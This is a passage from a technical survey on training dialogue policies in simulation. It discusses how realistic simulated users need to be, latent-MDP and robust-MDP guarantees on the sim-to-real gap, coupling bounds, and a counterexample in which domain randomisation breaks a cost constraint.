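The problem grows with the number of biased behaviours. If five behaviours have the same bias and the program draws each independently, a simulated caller is realistic in all five about once in 6,600 conversations. A training run of 100,000 dialogues would contain about 15 such callers, so the policy hardly learns from the real combination even though it lies inside the training range. Moving the centre to 3 words would help far more than widening the range, but it requires recordings of real callers.

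Varying a simulated user can also fail to change the behaviour that matters, or change it in the wrong direction. Zhou, Sun and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions on 50 tasks, asking it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt, push back and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Standard instructions | Varied behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite turns | 11% | 44% | 28% |
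| Share of the user's words in the first two turns | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Turns expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Turns expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Turns that change strategy | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| User-Sim Index | | 70.9 | 64.6 |

Politeness and the timing of information moved towards the human figures. Uncertainty had been close to the human rate but rose to twice that rate, and emotion fell even though the simulator was instructed to show frustration. The calibration error also rose, from 0.18 to 0.29, so the agent's success rate with this simulator predicted its success with people less accurately. The test used only one prompt and one model, and better instructions might work. The result still shows that designers have to measure how a randomised simulator behaves, because a setting called "impatient" may not produce impatient users.

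### Whether a simulator has to be realistic

Some unrealistic simulators train useful policies. Tobin and colleagues trained on crude images with random colours, and the policies that Kreyssig and colleagues trained on the agenda-based simulator succeeded with about 90% of human callers. One view is that a simulator only has to exercise the skills that real conversations need, such as noticing a contradiction or asking for a missing detail. A caller who contradicts every second statement is implausible but might teach an agent to check. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) partly adopts this standard by judging simulated callers on both their realism and whether they expose weaknesses in a customer-service agent.

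In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether realism matters for training. They trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users and kept the rest of the training the same. Three of the simulators were language models told to play a user, and the fourth was a model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat. The table gives results on WildBench, a set of 1,024 held-out conversations. The assistant writes the next reply in each conversation, and a judge compares it with a checklist.

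| Training partner | Checklist items met | Win rate over the original assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 51.1% | |
| Role-playing model | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-playing model, real opening messages | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-playing model, random personalities | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Model fine-tuned on real users | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Recorded conversations, no simulator | 61.0% | 67.9% |

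Random personalities are the closest of these to domain randomisation. They improved on the basic role-playing model but did not clearly beat the version with real opening messages, winning 51.0% of direct comparisons (±2.8 points). Fine-tuning on real users helped more than either.

The researchers then had 283 people work on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side. The assistant trained with the basic role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons with the original, indistinguishable from no improvement. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the original and 57.3% against the assistant trained with the role-playing model. Testing each assistant only with its own training partner would have hidden the difference. With the role-playing model as the user, the two trained assistants scored 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100. With the fine-tuned simulator, they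 scored 72.9 and 82.5.

Suh and colleagues compared simulators with people on nine measures, only some of which predicted the quality of the trained assistant. Simulators generally produced better assistants if their messages were closer in meaning to what the person wrote next, had a more human spread of lengths, and ended the conversation at the right time. Similarity to people in word length and capitalisation had no such relation to the assistant's quality. With so few simulators, some of these patterns may be due to chance, but an assistant plausibly learns more from when a user ends the conversation than from how the user capitalises words. Using a larger language model helped the fine-tuned simulator but did not significantly help the role-playing one.

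The study weakens the case for unrealistic simulators but does not refute it. The fine-tuned user was more realistic, but it was also harder to help because it withheld information and made ambiguous requests. All the assistants scored lowest with users of this kind, so a deliberately difficult but unrealistic user might have taught the same skills. The benefit was largest in creative writing and role-playing. There was no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where success depends less on responding to the user.

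An assistant trained on recorded conversations scored about as well on WildBench as one trained with the fine-tuned simulator, although it had no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. But WildBench scores only a single reply, so it can't measure whether an early question prevents a later error. Booking systems depend on such questions, and Suh and colleagues did not test a booking system.

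The most important user behaviour to simulate accurately for a dialogue policy is probably how users respond to the system's mistakes. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, the simulated caller was satisfied at the end of 2,072 calls, but the agent had failed to complete the task correctly in 54.2% of them. This may be realistic, since a real caller also hears "your payment is recorded" without seeing the account. If so, a policy cannot rely on callers to object when it makes a mistake. The policy in the two-channel example did rely on this, because it used past errors to recognise a noisy line. A policy trained on simulated callers who always notice mistakes would learn to treat the absence of an objection as confirmation.

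## Guarantees when deployment conditions lie within the training range

Experiments measure a policy's performance only in the conditions tested, whereas a proof can cover every condition in a set, given certain assumptions about the set. The main assumption here is that one of the simulated environments exactly matches the real one. No dialogue simulator meets this assumption, because simulated users and audio differ too much from real ones. The proofs therefore describe a best case, in which the simulator includes the real environment and the policy loses reward only because it does not know which environment it is in.

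### The latent MDP and the sim-to-real gap

Chen and colleagues start from a set of $M$ environments, $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_M$. Each is an MDP, and they share the same states, actions, rewards and starting state but differ in their transition probabilities. In dialogue, each environment might represent one recognition error rate or one type of user. An episode lasts $H$ steps, and each step gives a reward between 0 and 1. In their latent MDP, the simulator draws one environment uniformly at random for each training episode, without revealing which.

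Let $V(\pi,\xi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\xi$, and let $V^*(\xi)$ be the highest value that any policy can reach there. If $\xi^*$ is the real environment, the sim-to-real gap is

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = V^*(\xi^*) - V(\pi,\xi^*)$$

This comparison is demanding because the best policy for $\xi^*$ is tailored to that environment from the first step, while the trained policy has to infer the environment as it interacts. The gap is at most $H$, the largest possible total reward.

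Chen and colleagues do not analyse a particular training algorithm. They assume that training finds the policy with the best average over the set:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DR}} = \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} V(\pi,\xi_i)$$

Here $\Pi$ contains every policy that can use the whole history of states and actions. The theorems do not cover a policy without memory, or one whose training stopped too early, as it did for some of Lemon and Liu's policies.

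### The reduction lemma

$\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}$ is hard to analyse directly because its definition gives its average performance but not its behaviour. Chen and colleagues construct another policy, $\hat\pi$, whose behaviour they can describe step by step, and use it to bound the loss of $\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}$.

**Lemma.** If some policy $\hat\pi$ in $\Pi$ satisfies $V^*(\xi_i) - V(\hat\pi,\xi_i) \le C$ in every environment, then $\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}) \le MC$, whichever environment is real.

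**Proof.** Write $g_i(\pi) = V^*(\xi_i) - V(\pi,\xi_i)$ for the loss of policy $\pi$ in environment $i$. The values $V^*(\xi_i)$ do not depend on the policy, so the policy with the highest average reward also has the lowest average loss. Therefore

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} g_i(\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}) \le \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} g_i(\hat\pi) \le C$$

Multiplying by $M$, the losses of $\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}$ add up to at most $MC$. None of them is negative, because no policy can beat $V^*(\xi_i)$ in environment $i$. Each loss is therefore at most $MC$, including the one in the real environment. ∎

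The factor $M$ reflects a weakness of averaging. Suppose there are ten channels, and a cautious policy loses 1 point on each of them. A bolder policy loses nothing on nine channels and 9 points on the tenth. Its average loss is 0.9, so training selects it despite the larger loss on the tenth channel. If imperfect training leaves the policy's average reward $\eta$ below the best, the same argument gives a bound of $M(C+\eta)$, because the whole shortfall could come from one channel.

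### Bounds for a finite set of environments

The remaining step is to find a policy $\hat\pi$ with a small $C$. Chen and colleagues assume that some policy can get from any state to any other within $D$ steps on average, where $D$ is called the diameter.

**Separated environments.** Suppose that for any two environments there is a state and an action for which their next-state probabilities differ by at least $\delta$, adding up the absolute differences over all next states. The policy $\hat\pi$ can then work by elimination. It takes two candidate environments, goes to the state where they disagree most, tries the informative action many times, and drops the candidate that makes the results less likely. After $M-1$ comparisons one candidate remains, and $\hat\pi$ follows the best policy for it. With $S$ states, this leads to

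$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}) = O\!\left(\frac{D M^3 \log(MH)\,\log^2(SMH/\delta)}{\delta^4}\right)$$

where $O$ hides a constant factor. One factor of $M$ comes from the number of comparisons and another from the lemma. The third arises because $\hat\pi$ does not know which route leads to the informative state, so it tries the best route for each environment in turn. The horizon $H$ appears only inside logarithms, since $\hat\pi$ loses almost nothing after it has identified the environment. Fickinger and colleagues later tightened the proof and replaced the squared term by $\log^2(S/\delta^2)$, which does not depend on $H$.

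**Environments that may be nearly identical.** Telling two very similar environments apart could take longer than the episode, but confusing them also costs little. Here $\hat\pi$ is optimistic. It acts as if it were in the candidate environment that promises the highest reward per step, and drops that candidate when its predictions fail by more than chance would explain. As long as the predictions hold, $\hat\pi$ earns roughly what the candidate promised, which is at least as much as the real environment allows. Its loss is of order $D\sqrt{MH\log(MH)}$, and the lemma multiplies this by $M$:

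$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}) = O\!\left(D\sqrt{M^3 H\log(MH)}\right)$$

The total loss grows with the length of the episode, but the loss per step shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{H}$, apart from the logarithm.

Chen and colleagues also prove that for any policy, even one with full memory, there is a set of $M$ environments in which its gap is at least of order $\sqrt{DMH}$. No method can therefore improve on the $\sqrt{H}$ growth in general. The upper bound is larger than this lower bound by a factor of about $M\sqrt{D}$, part of which may be avoidable. The lower bound requires at least 100 environments and long episodes. With 10 actions and 100 environments, its conditions imply a diameter of at least 40 and at least 4,000 steps, so it does not show that a policy must have a gap this large in a short dialogue.

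### The size of the bounds for a dialogue

Take a booking system with $M = 10$ simulated conditions, a diameter of $D = 5$ turns and dialogues of $H = 25$ turns. Using natural logarithms and setting the hidden constant to 1, the bound without separation is

$$5\sqrt{10^3 \times 25 \times \log 250} \approx 1{,}860$$

The largest possible gap is 25, so the theorem gives no information about this system. Smaller sets of environments do not help enough, and longer episodes help only when they are extremely long.

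| Environments $M$ | Diameter $D$ | Steps $H$ | Bound | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25 | 28 | 25 |
| 2 | 5 | 25 | 140 | 25 |
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 1,860 | 25 |
| 10 | 5 | 1,000 | 15,200 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 1,000,000 | 635,000 | 1,000,000 |

With ten environments and a diameter of 5, the bound falls below $H$ only after about 379,000 steps. These figures understate the number of steps needed, because they treat the constants in the proof as 1 when they are larger. Rescaling the rewards makes no difference, since it multiplies the bound and the largest possible gap by the same number.

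The bound for separated environments is even larger. If the ten conditions are error rates from 5% to 50% in steps of five percentage points, neighbouring conditions have $\delta = 0.1$, and $DM^3/\delta^4$ is 50 million before including the logarithmic factors. The bound is this large partly because the proof is loose, but short dialogues also contain little evidence about the error rate. To distinguish an error rate of 15% from one of 20%, with a 10% chance of a mistake either way, a system would need to know whether it had been right in each of about 380 turns, while the telephone dialogues in Weisz and colleagues' experiment lasted about six turns.

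A policy whose bound is above the maximum may still perform well, as many policies trained in simulation have, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

A designer who assumes that the real environment is one of the $M$ simulated ones can do better by measuring the gap directly. They can train a specialist policy for each environment and compare it there with the policy trained on all of them. The largest difference estimates the largest possible sim-to-real gap, provided that the specialists are close to optimal. Lemon and Liu's results allow a similar comparison. Their policy trained on cooperative users in high noise scored best in three of the four test conditions and 11.5 points below the best policy in the fourth. If real calls matched one of those conditions, this policy would score at most 11.5 points below the best of the policies they trained.

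### Calls that end and actions that cannot be undone

The assumption of a finite diameter fails in almost every dialogue. Once a caller hangs up, no action can resume the conversation, and a system that has issued a non-refundable ticket cannot return to the state before the sale.

Chen and colleagues show with a simple example that the assumption is necessary. The policy first chooses among $M$ actions, with no evidence about which environment it is in. In environment $i$, only action $i$ leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 on every later step. Every other action leads to a state that gives no reward, and the policy cannot leave either kind of state. With ten environments, any policy chooses correctly in one of them on average, so the average loss is 90% of the achievable reward. This loss grows in proportion to $H$, and memory cannot reduce it because the evidence arrives after the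 decision. In a booking system, a confirmation question before the sale provides evidence in time, and a cancellation period makes the action reversible.

The diameter can become finite again if the model treats a hang-up as the start of the next call. $H$ then counts turns across many calls, and 379,000 steps correspond to about 15,000 calls of 25 turns. Reducing the bound to a tenth of the largest possible gap would take about 50 million steps, or two million calls. This version of the guarantee applies only to conditions that stay the same from call to call, such as the words a particular recogniser tends to confuse, and not to the noise on one person's line. The policy would also have to carry its memory from one caller to the next.

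### Infinitely many environments

Most simulators draw error rates and similar settings from a continuous range, so the probability of drawing exactly the real value is zero. Chen and colleagues therefore require the simulator to draw environments close to the real one with positive probability, and the policy to perform similarly in all of them. Let $d$ be a measure of distance between environments. For some distance $\varepsilon_0$ and constant $L$, any two environments $\xi$ and $\xi'$ within $\varepsilon_0$ of the real one must satisfy

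$$|V(\pi_{\mathrm{DR}},\xi) - V(\pi_{\mathrm{DR}},\xi')| \le L\, d(\xi,\xi')$$

For any $\varepsilon$ below $\varepsilon_0$, the gap is then

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}) = O\!\left(\frac{D\sqrt{d_e H \log(H\,\mathcal{N})}}{\rho(B_\varepsilon)} + L\varepsilon\right)$$

The denominator $\rho(B_\varepsilon)$ is the probability that the simulator draws an environment within $\varepsilon$ of the real one. The other two new symbols, $\mathcal{N}$ and $d_e$, replace $M$ as measures of how varied the set of environments is. $\mathcal{N}$ is the number of representative prediction functions needed to approximate every environment's prediction function to within $1/H$. The eluder dimension $d_e$ is, roughly, the length of the longest sequence of observations in which each could still be surprising given the earlier ones.

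If a simulator draws the error rate evenly between 0% and 50%, only 4% of dialogues have a rate within one percentage point of a real rate of 20%, and the bound grows by a factor of 25. This factor rises quickly with the number of parameters. PyDial draws 26 parameters for its simulated users. Even if each independently had a 50% chance of being close to the real value, all 26 would be close in only one dialogue in 67 million. Hu, Zhong and colleagues also object, in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022), that continuous simulators rarely produce a close match with any fixed probability.

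Without the smoothness condition, the policy with the best average score can ignore a rare environment completely. In an example adapted from Chen and colleagues, a system chooses between two actions on each of 25 turns. The ordinary action always earns 0.5 points. The alternative earns less than 0.25 in 104 of 105 environments, but 1 in the last. Trying the alternative once loses more than 0.25 points in each of the 104 environments, or more than 26 in total, and could gain at most 12.5 in the last. The policy with the best average therefore never tries it, and misses 12.5 of the 25 available points in the rare environment. Similarly, a dialogue policy might never learn to ask for keypad input if that helps only on one rare kind of line.

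### Partly observed states

In Chen and colleagues' theorems, the policy observes the true state at every step and only the environment is hidden, but a dialogue policy does not observe what the caller wants. Using the belief state instead does not solve this, because Bayes' rule needs the probability of each recognition result, which depends on the unknown environment. A tracker set for a 5% error rate and one set for 30% compute different beliefs from the same words. Using the whole transcript as the state would make the diameter infinite, because a conversation never returns to an earlier transcript.

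Hu and colleagues prove a result for systems with hidden states, though of a kind common in engineering rather than in dialogue:

$$x_{h+1} = A x_h + B u_h + w_h, \qquad y_h = C x_h + z_h$$

The policy chooses the action $u_h$ after seeing the observation $y_h$, but it never sees the state $x_h$. The matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ differ between environments, while $w_h$ and $z_h$ are Gaussian noise. If the systems are stable and meet some further technical conditions, the gap is at most of order $\sqrt{\delta_{\mathcal{E}} H}$, up to logarithmic factors. The complexity $\delta_{\mathcal{E}}$ of the set of simulators is at most polynomial in the dimensions of the state, action and observation. A gap of order $\sqrt{H}$ is provably unavoidable.

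Their theorem does not cover domain randomisation. It applies to a policy trained to minimise its largest loss across the set:

$$\min_\pi \max_{\xi} \big[V^*(\xi) - V(\pi,\xi)\big]$$

This objective avoids the factor $M$ in the reduction lemma, because the resulting policy's largest loss cannot exceed that of $\hat\pi$. It also differs from maximising the worst-case reward. A channel on which every policy does badly has a low $V^*(\xi)$, so its difficulty alone does not make the loss large. If a channel with 30% accuracy is added to the two-channel example, minimising the largest loss favours confirming every request, with a loss of at most 1.4 points, whereas maximising the worst-case reward favours eliciting every request. Hu and colleagues suggest this kind of training for cases where domain randomisation performs poorly, but leave open how to do it efficiently.

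The proof relies on the influence of old observations fading exponentially, as it does in a stable system, so that a short recent history is enough to estimate the state. If the proof had to use the full history, $\delta_{\mathcal{E}}$ would grow in proportion to $H$ and the bound would be useless. Old observations do not fade this way in dialogue, where a destination named in the first turn matters just as much in the tenth. The noise also differs, since recognition errors replace one city with another instead of shifting a measurement slightly. Hidden states alone do not rule out a guarantee of order $\sqrt{H}$, but the proof does not extend directly to dialogue.

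### Fitting the range to recordings

A narrower training range would reduce the performance lost by averaging if it still contained the real environment. Fickinger and colleagues study when recordings can provide such a range. As described earlier, they choose the distribution over simulator parameters that makes the recorded transitions most probable. For the proofs, they use a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, which they estimate from $N$ recorded transitions as $\hat\mu_N$ and $\hat\Sigma_N$.

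The recordings come from one real system with parameters $\xi^*$. Fickinger and colleagues prove under four assumptions that $(\hat\mu_N,\hat\Sigma_N)$ converges in probability to $(\xi^*, 0)$ (weak consistency). A fifth assumption gives strong consistency.

| Assumption | Requirement | Application to dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Regular simulator | Transition probabilities are bounded and change continuously with the parameters | Usually holds for parameters such as error rates |
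| 2. Bounded search | The search for $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ covers a closed and bounded set | Designers can set limits |
| 3. Positive probability | Every candidate distribution gives every recorded transition at least some fixed positive probability | Fails if a recording contains an event that the simulator cannot produce, such as an invented "yes" after silence |
| 4. Identifiability | Only $(\xi^*,0)$ reproduces the real probabilities for the states and actions in the recordings | Fails if the recorded system never took an informative action |
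| 5. Uniform Lipschitz continuity | A small change in $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ changes the log-probability of any transition by at most a fixed multiple of that change | Follows from assumption 3 if probabilities vary smoothly enough with the parameters |

The proof of weak consistency has two steps. First, the expected log-probability of a transition equals a constant minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real and the fitted probabilities, averaged over the recorded states and actions. This divergence is zero only when the probabilities are the same, so assumption 4 makes $(\xi^*,0)$ the only maximiser. Second, as $N$ grows, the average log-probability over the recordings approaches its expected value for all candidates at once, so its maximiser approaches $(\xi^*,0)$.

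Weak consistency means that, for any chosen tolerance, the probability that the estimate differs from $\xi^*$ by more than that tolerance goes to zero as $N$ grows. Strong consistency means that, with probability one, the estimate eventually comes within the tolerance and stays there as more calls are recorded. Neither result specifies how many calls a designer should record.

Fickinger and colleagues also relax some of the conditions. The basic theorem assumes that transitions are independent. Successive turns of a call are not, but weak consistency also holds for dependent data whose statistical pattern stays the same over time. It also holds when some transitions have very low probability, provided they are rare enough. If identifiability fails, the estimate approaches the set of distributions that cannot be distinguished using the recordings. For example, if the recorded system never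 asked callers to repeat a request, no number of recordings will show how often a repeat is recognised correctly. In the examples with MovieBot's rewards, that rate determined whether asking again was worthwhile.

Better ranges also tighten the bounds on the gap. In the reduction lemma, $M$ is one divided by the probability of drawing the real environment. With enough data, the fitted distribution puts more than half its probability near the real parameters, so a factor of 2 can replace $M$, apart from the small term $L\varepsilon$. In the example with ten conditions and 25 turns, this lowers the bound from 1,860 to about 370, which is still far above 25.

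### Rates of learning in linear systems

More precise results exist for linear systems in which the controller sees the full state. In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) use $N$ experiments on the real system to estimate its parameters and a confidence region around the estimate. They then sample training systems uniformly from that region and choose the controller with the lowest average cost across them. The width of the region shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so quadrupling the number of experiments halves it.

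The controller's excess cost over the best possible controller shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. This is the best achievable rate, and training on the single best estimate also achieves it. In the proof, randomisation only adds to the cost, because the bound contains a term that grows with the variance of the range and would be zero if the range had no width. Any benefit should appear when data are scarce and the best estimate may be badly wrong. Fujinami and colleagues support this with simulations but leave the proof to future work.

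These results, like Chen and colleagues' theorems, assume that training finds the policy with the best average. Fujinami and colleagues prove that policy gradient training does so for linear systems if the sampled systems are similar enough. Even in the most favourable case, their proof requires the matrices describing any two systems to differ by no more than two millionths in matrix norm, though training may well succeed without meeting this condition. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) analyses a different algorithm, which lowers the average cost at every iteration and keeps the controlled systems stable. The guarantee that it reaches the best controller requires a further condition, called gradient dominance. Neural networks trained on simulated conversations are much harder to analyse than these linear systems.

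### Callers with different channels

Fickinger and colleagues' range shrinks to a single point as the data grow. This is appropriate for something all calls share, such as the recogniser's tendency to confuse two cities, but not for line noise or accent, which differ between callers no matter how many calls the designer records.

Their turn-by-turn likelihood is also the same for a mixture of channels as for a single channel with the same average accuracy. So if the fitted parameter is the recogniser's accuracy, assumption 4 fails even when all calls share one channel.

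A fit to whole calls can separate the two, given enough data. In the two-channel example, the system gets both of two requests right in 72.0% of calls, compared with 70.6% if every call had the same 84% accuracy. About 700 calls with two known results each would give an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level.

When callers differ, a distribution $\rho^*$ over conditions describes the real environment better than a single $\xi^*$. If the simulator draws conditions from exactly this distribution, $\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}$ is by definition the best policy on average for real callers, at any dialogue length. It still has a positive sim-to-real gap in some conditions, but only because the gap compares it with policies that know each caller's channel in advance.

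The reduction lemma extends to a simulator that draws from a different distribution $\rho$. Suppose no condition is more than $\kappa$ times as common among real callers as in training, so that $\rho^*(\xi) \le \kappa\rho(\xi)$. Writing $g(\xi)$ for the loss of $\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}$ in condition $\xi$, the average loss over real callers satisfies

$$\sum_\xi \rho^*(\xi)\, g(\xi) \le \kappa \sum_\xi \rho(\xi)\, g(\xi) \le \kappa C$$

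If every real call comes from one of $M$ equally likely training conditions, $\kappa$ equals $M$ and the bound reduces to the original lemma. If training uses ten conditions equally often and none accounts for more than 30% of real calls, $\kappa$ is at most 3. The average loss is then at most $3C$, although the loss for callers in a single condition could still be as high as $10C$. If real calls include a condition that training leaves out, no finite $\kappa$ exists and the bound does not apply.

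## Guarantees when deployment conditions lie outside the training range

The latent MDP theorems of Chen and colleagues require a simulator that includes the real environment or samples environments close to it. A guarantee for other conditions needs a different assumption, usually a limit on how far the real environment lies from the simulated ones. Such a limit can be reasonable for a robot's sensors but very hard to justify for recognition errors.

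### A bound from coupling

The simplest guarantee uses total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two channels give to any event. Suppose that, after the same history and the same words from the caller, a simulated channel passes observation $o$ to the policy with probability $P(o)$ and the real channel does so with probability $Q(o)$. Then

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_o |P(o)-Q(o)| = \max_A |P(A)-Q(A)|$$

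where $A$ is any set of observations. Total variation is 0 if the channels behave identically and 1 if they never produce the same output. In the two-city example, a channel with a 5% error rate and one with a 20% error rate have a total variation of 0.15.

A coupling defines two random processes jointly so that they agree as often as possible. Here, a simulated call and a real call share the same caller, the same policy and the same random draws for everything except recognition. The two channels' observation distributions overlap by $1-\mathrm{TV}$, so a joint draw can make the two observations identical with that probability while giving each channel its correct distribution.

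Now suppose that the total variation is at most $\varepsilon$ at every turn, whatever the history. The first observations match with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. If they match, the policy acts the same way in both calls, the caller replies the same way, and the second turn starts from the same history. After $H$ turns the two calls are still identical with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^H$, and identical calls have the same outcome. Therefore

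$$|P_{\text{real}}(\text{success}) - P_{\text{sim}}(\text{success})| \le 1-(1-\varepsilon)^H$$

| $\varepsilon$ per turn | Largest change over 8 turns | A 90% success rate could fall to | Largest change over 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8 points | 82% | 22 points |
| 0.02 | 15 points | 75% | 40 points |
| 0.05 | 34 points | 56% | 72 points |
| 0.15 | 73 points | 17% | 98 points |

The 90% must be the success rate in the simulated condition nearest to reality, and that rate may be lower than the average over the training range. A designer who does not know which condition is nearest can use the lowest success rate in the range. If simulated callers behave differently from real ones, $\varepsilon$ must also include that difference.

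The argument also applies to total reward if the bound is multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest possible totals. This scaled bound holds for both the best policy and the trained one, so a sim-to-real gap proved for the nearest simulated condition grows by at most twice the scaled bound.

Some policies lose as much performance as the bound allows. Suppose a policy needs eight details, never confirms any of them, and trains on a channel without errors. If the real channel corrupts each detail 2% of the time, success falls from 100% to 85%.

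A policy that can recover from errors loses much less than the bound allows. Suppose the two-city system asks until one city is two answers ahead, and picks at random if neither has that lead after eight questions. When the error rate rises from 5% to 20%, its success rate falls from 99.7% to 93.7%, a loss of 6 points compared with the 73 allowed by the bound. The bound is loose here because it counts a call as failed as soon as one observation differs.

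### Why error rates do not supply ε

An error rate compares a channel's output with what the caller said, whereas $\varepsilon$ compares the real channel with a simulated one. Suppose both channels get the city wrong 20% of the time, but when wrong, the simulated one always returns Austin and the real one always returns Houston. Their total variation is then 0.2, despite equal semantic error rates. If the policy receives only a slot value and errors do not depend on the history, the total variation is at least the difference between the two error rates and at most the larger of them. When both semantic error rates are 20%, $\varepsilon$ can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, and the bound for eight turns can be anywhere from 0 to 83 points.

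Persistent errors make the problem worse. Suppose the real recogniser always mishears one caller in five and never mishears the others. The semantic error rate is 20% at every turn, the same as in a simulator with independent errors. But after one error, the next answer is certain to be misheard by the real recogniser and has a 20% chance of being misheard in the simulator, so the total variation for that history is 0.8. The policy that waits for a lead of two answers books the right city for 80% of real callers, compared with 94% in the simulator.

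WER is an even poorer guide, because the same WER can correspond to very different total variations. If the simulator makes no errors, the total variation averaged over utterances equals the share of utterances in deployment with at least one error. A WER of 10% in ten-word utterances could mean one wrong word in every utterance, for an average total variation of 1.0, or one utterance in ten with every word wrong, for an average of 0.1. Language understanding can reduce the total variation but not increase it, because it maps different texts to the same dialogue act. A policy that receives only dialogue acts may therefore have a smaller $\varepsilon$ than a language model that is given the transcript. Confidence scores can increase $\varepsilon$, since the policy observes them as well.

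A discriminator can show that $\varepsilon$ is large. With equal numbers of real and simulated outputs, the best possible discriminator is right with probability $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$. Fazel-Zarandi and colleagues' discriminators reached 60% accuracy for MovieBot's text-level generator and 63% for its audio-level generator, which implies a total variation of at least 0.20 and 0.26 respectively. Even a total variation of 0.20 makes the bound for eight turns almost uninformative. A discriminator that fails does not prove that $\varepsilon$ is small, because a better one might succeed.

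### Robust MDPs

The coupling bound evaluates a policy after training. A robust MDP instead includes the possible mismatch in the calculation of the policy. Iyengar, in *Robust Dynamic Programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, both published the standard theory in 2005. For each state $s$ and action $a$, the designer specifies an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$ of transition distributions that might be the real one. The worst-case Bellman equation then gives the value of each state:

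$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}(s,a)} \Big[ r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s')\,V(s') \Big]$$

A program can compute $V$ backwards from the end of the dialogue. At the last turn, the action chosen in state $s$ has an expected reward of at least $V(s)$ under every distribution in the set. The same bound then holds for the expected total reward from each earlier turn, back to the start. The policy's real expected reward is therefore at least $V$ at the starting state, provided that every real transition distribution lies in its set.

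MovieBot's first set of rewards illustrates this. Suppose the system's hypothesis has a 0.9 probability of being right in the simulator, and the designer allows for a total variation of up to 0.15. In the worst case the probability is 0.75, where executing earns 4.5 points, confirming 5.5 and eliciting 4. The robust policy therefore confirms and has a guaranteed average of 5.5 points. If the simulator's probability is correct, confirming earns 1.4 points less per request than the best action.

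The guarantee assumes that the system hears the caller's yes or no correctly. If the recogniser turned half of all "no" answers into "yes", confirming at a probability of 0.75 would earn only 3.5 points. The designer could enlarge the set to include this error, but would have to anticipate it first.

The equation also uses the worst distribution for each state and action separately, a property known as rectangularity. This keeps the calculation manageable, but it allows line noise and accents to change at every turn. They usually stay the same for a whole call, so the guaranteed reward may be lower than necessary.

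Distributionally robust reinforcement learning defines the uncertainty set by a distance from an estimated distribution, and the choice of distance determines which unforeseen events the set can include. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of reality from the simulator is infinite if something happens in reality that has zero probability in simulation. If the simulator never produces a "yes" after silence, no Kullback–Leibler set of finite size includes a recogniser that does. A total variation set of size 0.02 includes such a recogniser only if it outputs "yes" after at most 2% of silences.

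Other versions, including the worst-fraction objective described earlier, allow for changes in the mix of simulated conditions. A policy's average performance over the worst tenth of conditions equals its lowest average under any new mix in which no condition is more than ten times as common as in training. This guarantee covers an unexpected mix of known conditions, but not conditions outside the training range.

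### A safety constraint that every simulator misjudges

Operators often want to limit harm as well as achieve a high average reward, for example by keeping the share of wrong tickets to at most 5%. A constrained MDP represents this limit with a separate cost and a budget for its expected total. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample showing that a policy trained with domain randomisation can exceed this budget even when every simulator is arbitrarily close to reality.

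The policy makes one choice, then the system enters one of two states and stays there. The first state gives 1 point of reward and 1 point of cost at every later step, and the second gives neither. In every simulator, the bold action leads to the first state with probability $\frac{1}{2}+\varepsilon$ and the cautious action with probability $\frac{1}{2}$. In reality, both probabilities are higher by $\varepsilon$. The budget equals the simulated cost of the bold action. The table uses $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a discount factor $\gamma = 0.95$, so each step counts 5% less than the one before.

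| Action | Cost in every simulator | Real cost | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 9.69 | 9.88 | 9.69 |
| Cautious | 9.50 | 9.69 | 9.69 |

Training selects the bold action because it earns more reward and appears to stay within the budget, but its real cost exceeds the budget by $\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, or 0.19. Changing how often each simulator appears in training does not help, because all of them err in the same direction by the same amount. The excess shrinks as the simulators become more accurate, and the example depends on the budget having no margin. Still, it shows that a policy that stays within the budget in many nearby simulators is not guaranteed to do so in deployment.

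The remedy is to add a margin that depends on the mismatch. Let $C_\xi(\pi)$ be the expected cost of policy $\pi$ in simulator $\xi$. Let $W_\xi(s,a)$ be the Wasserstein distance between simulated and real next states, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the expected future cost changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between states, then

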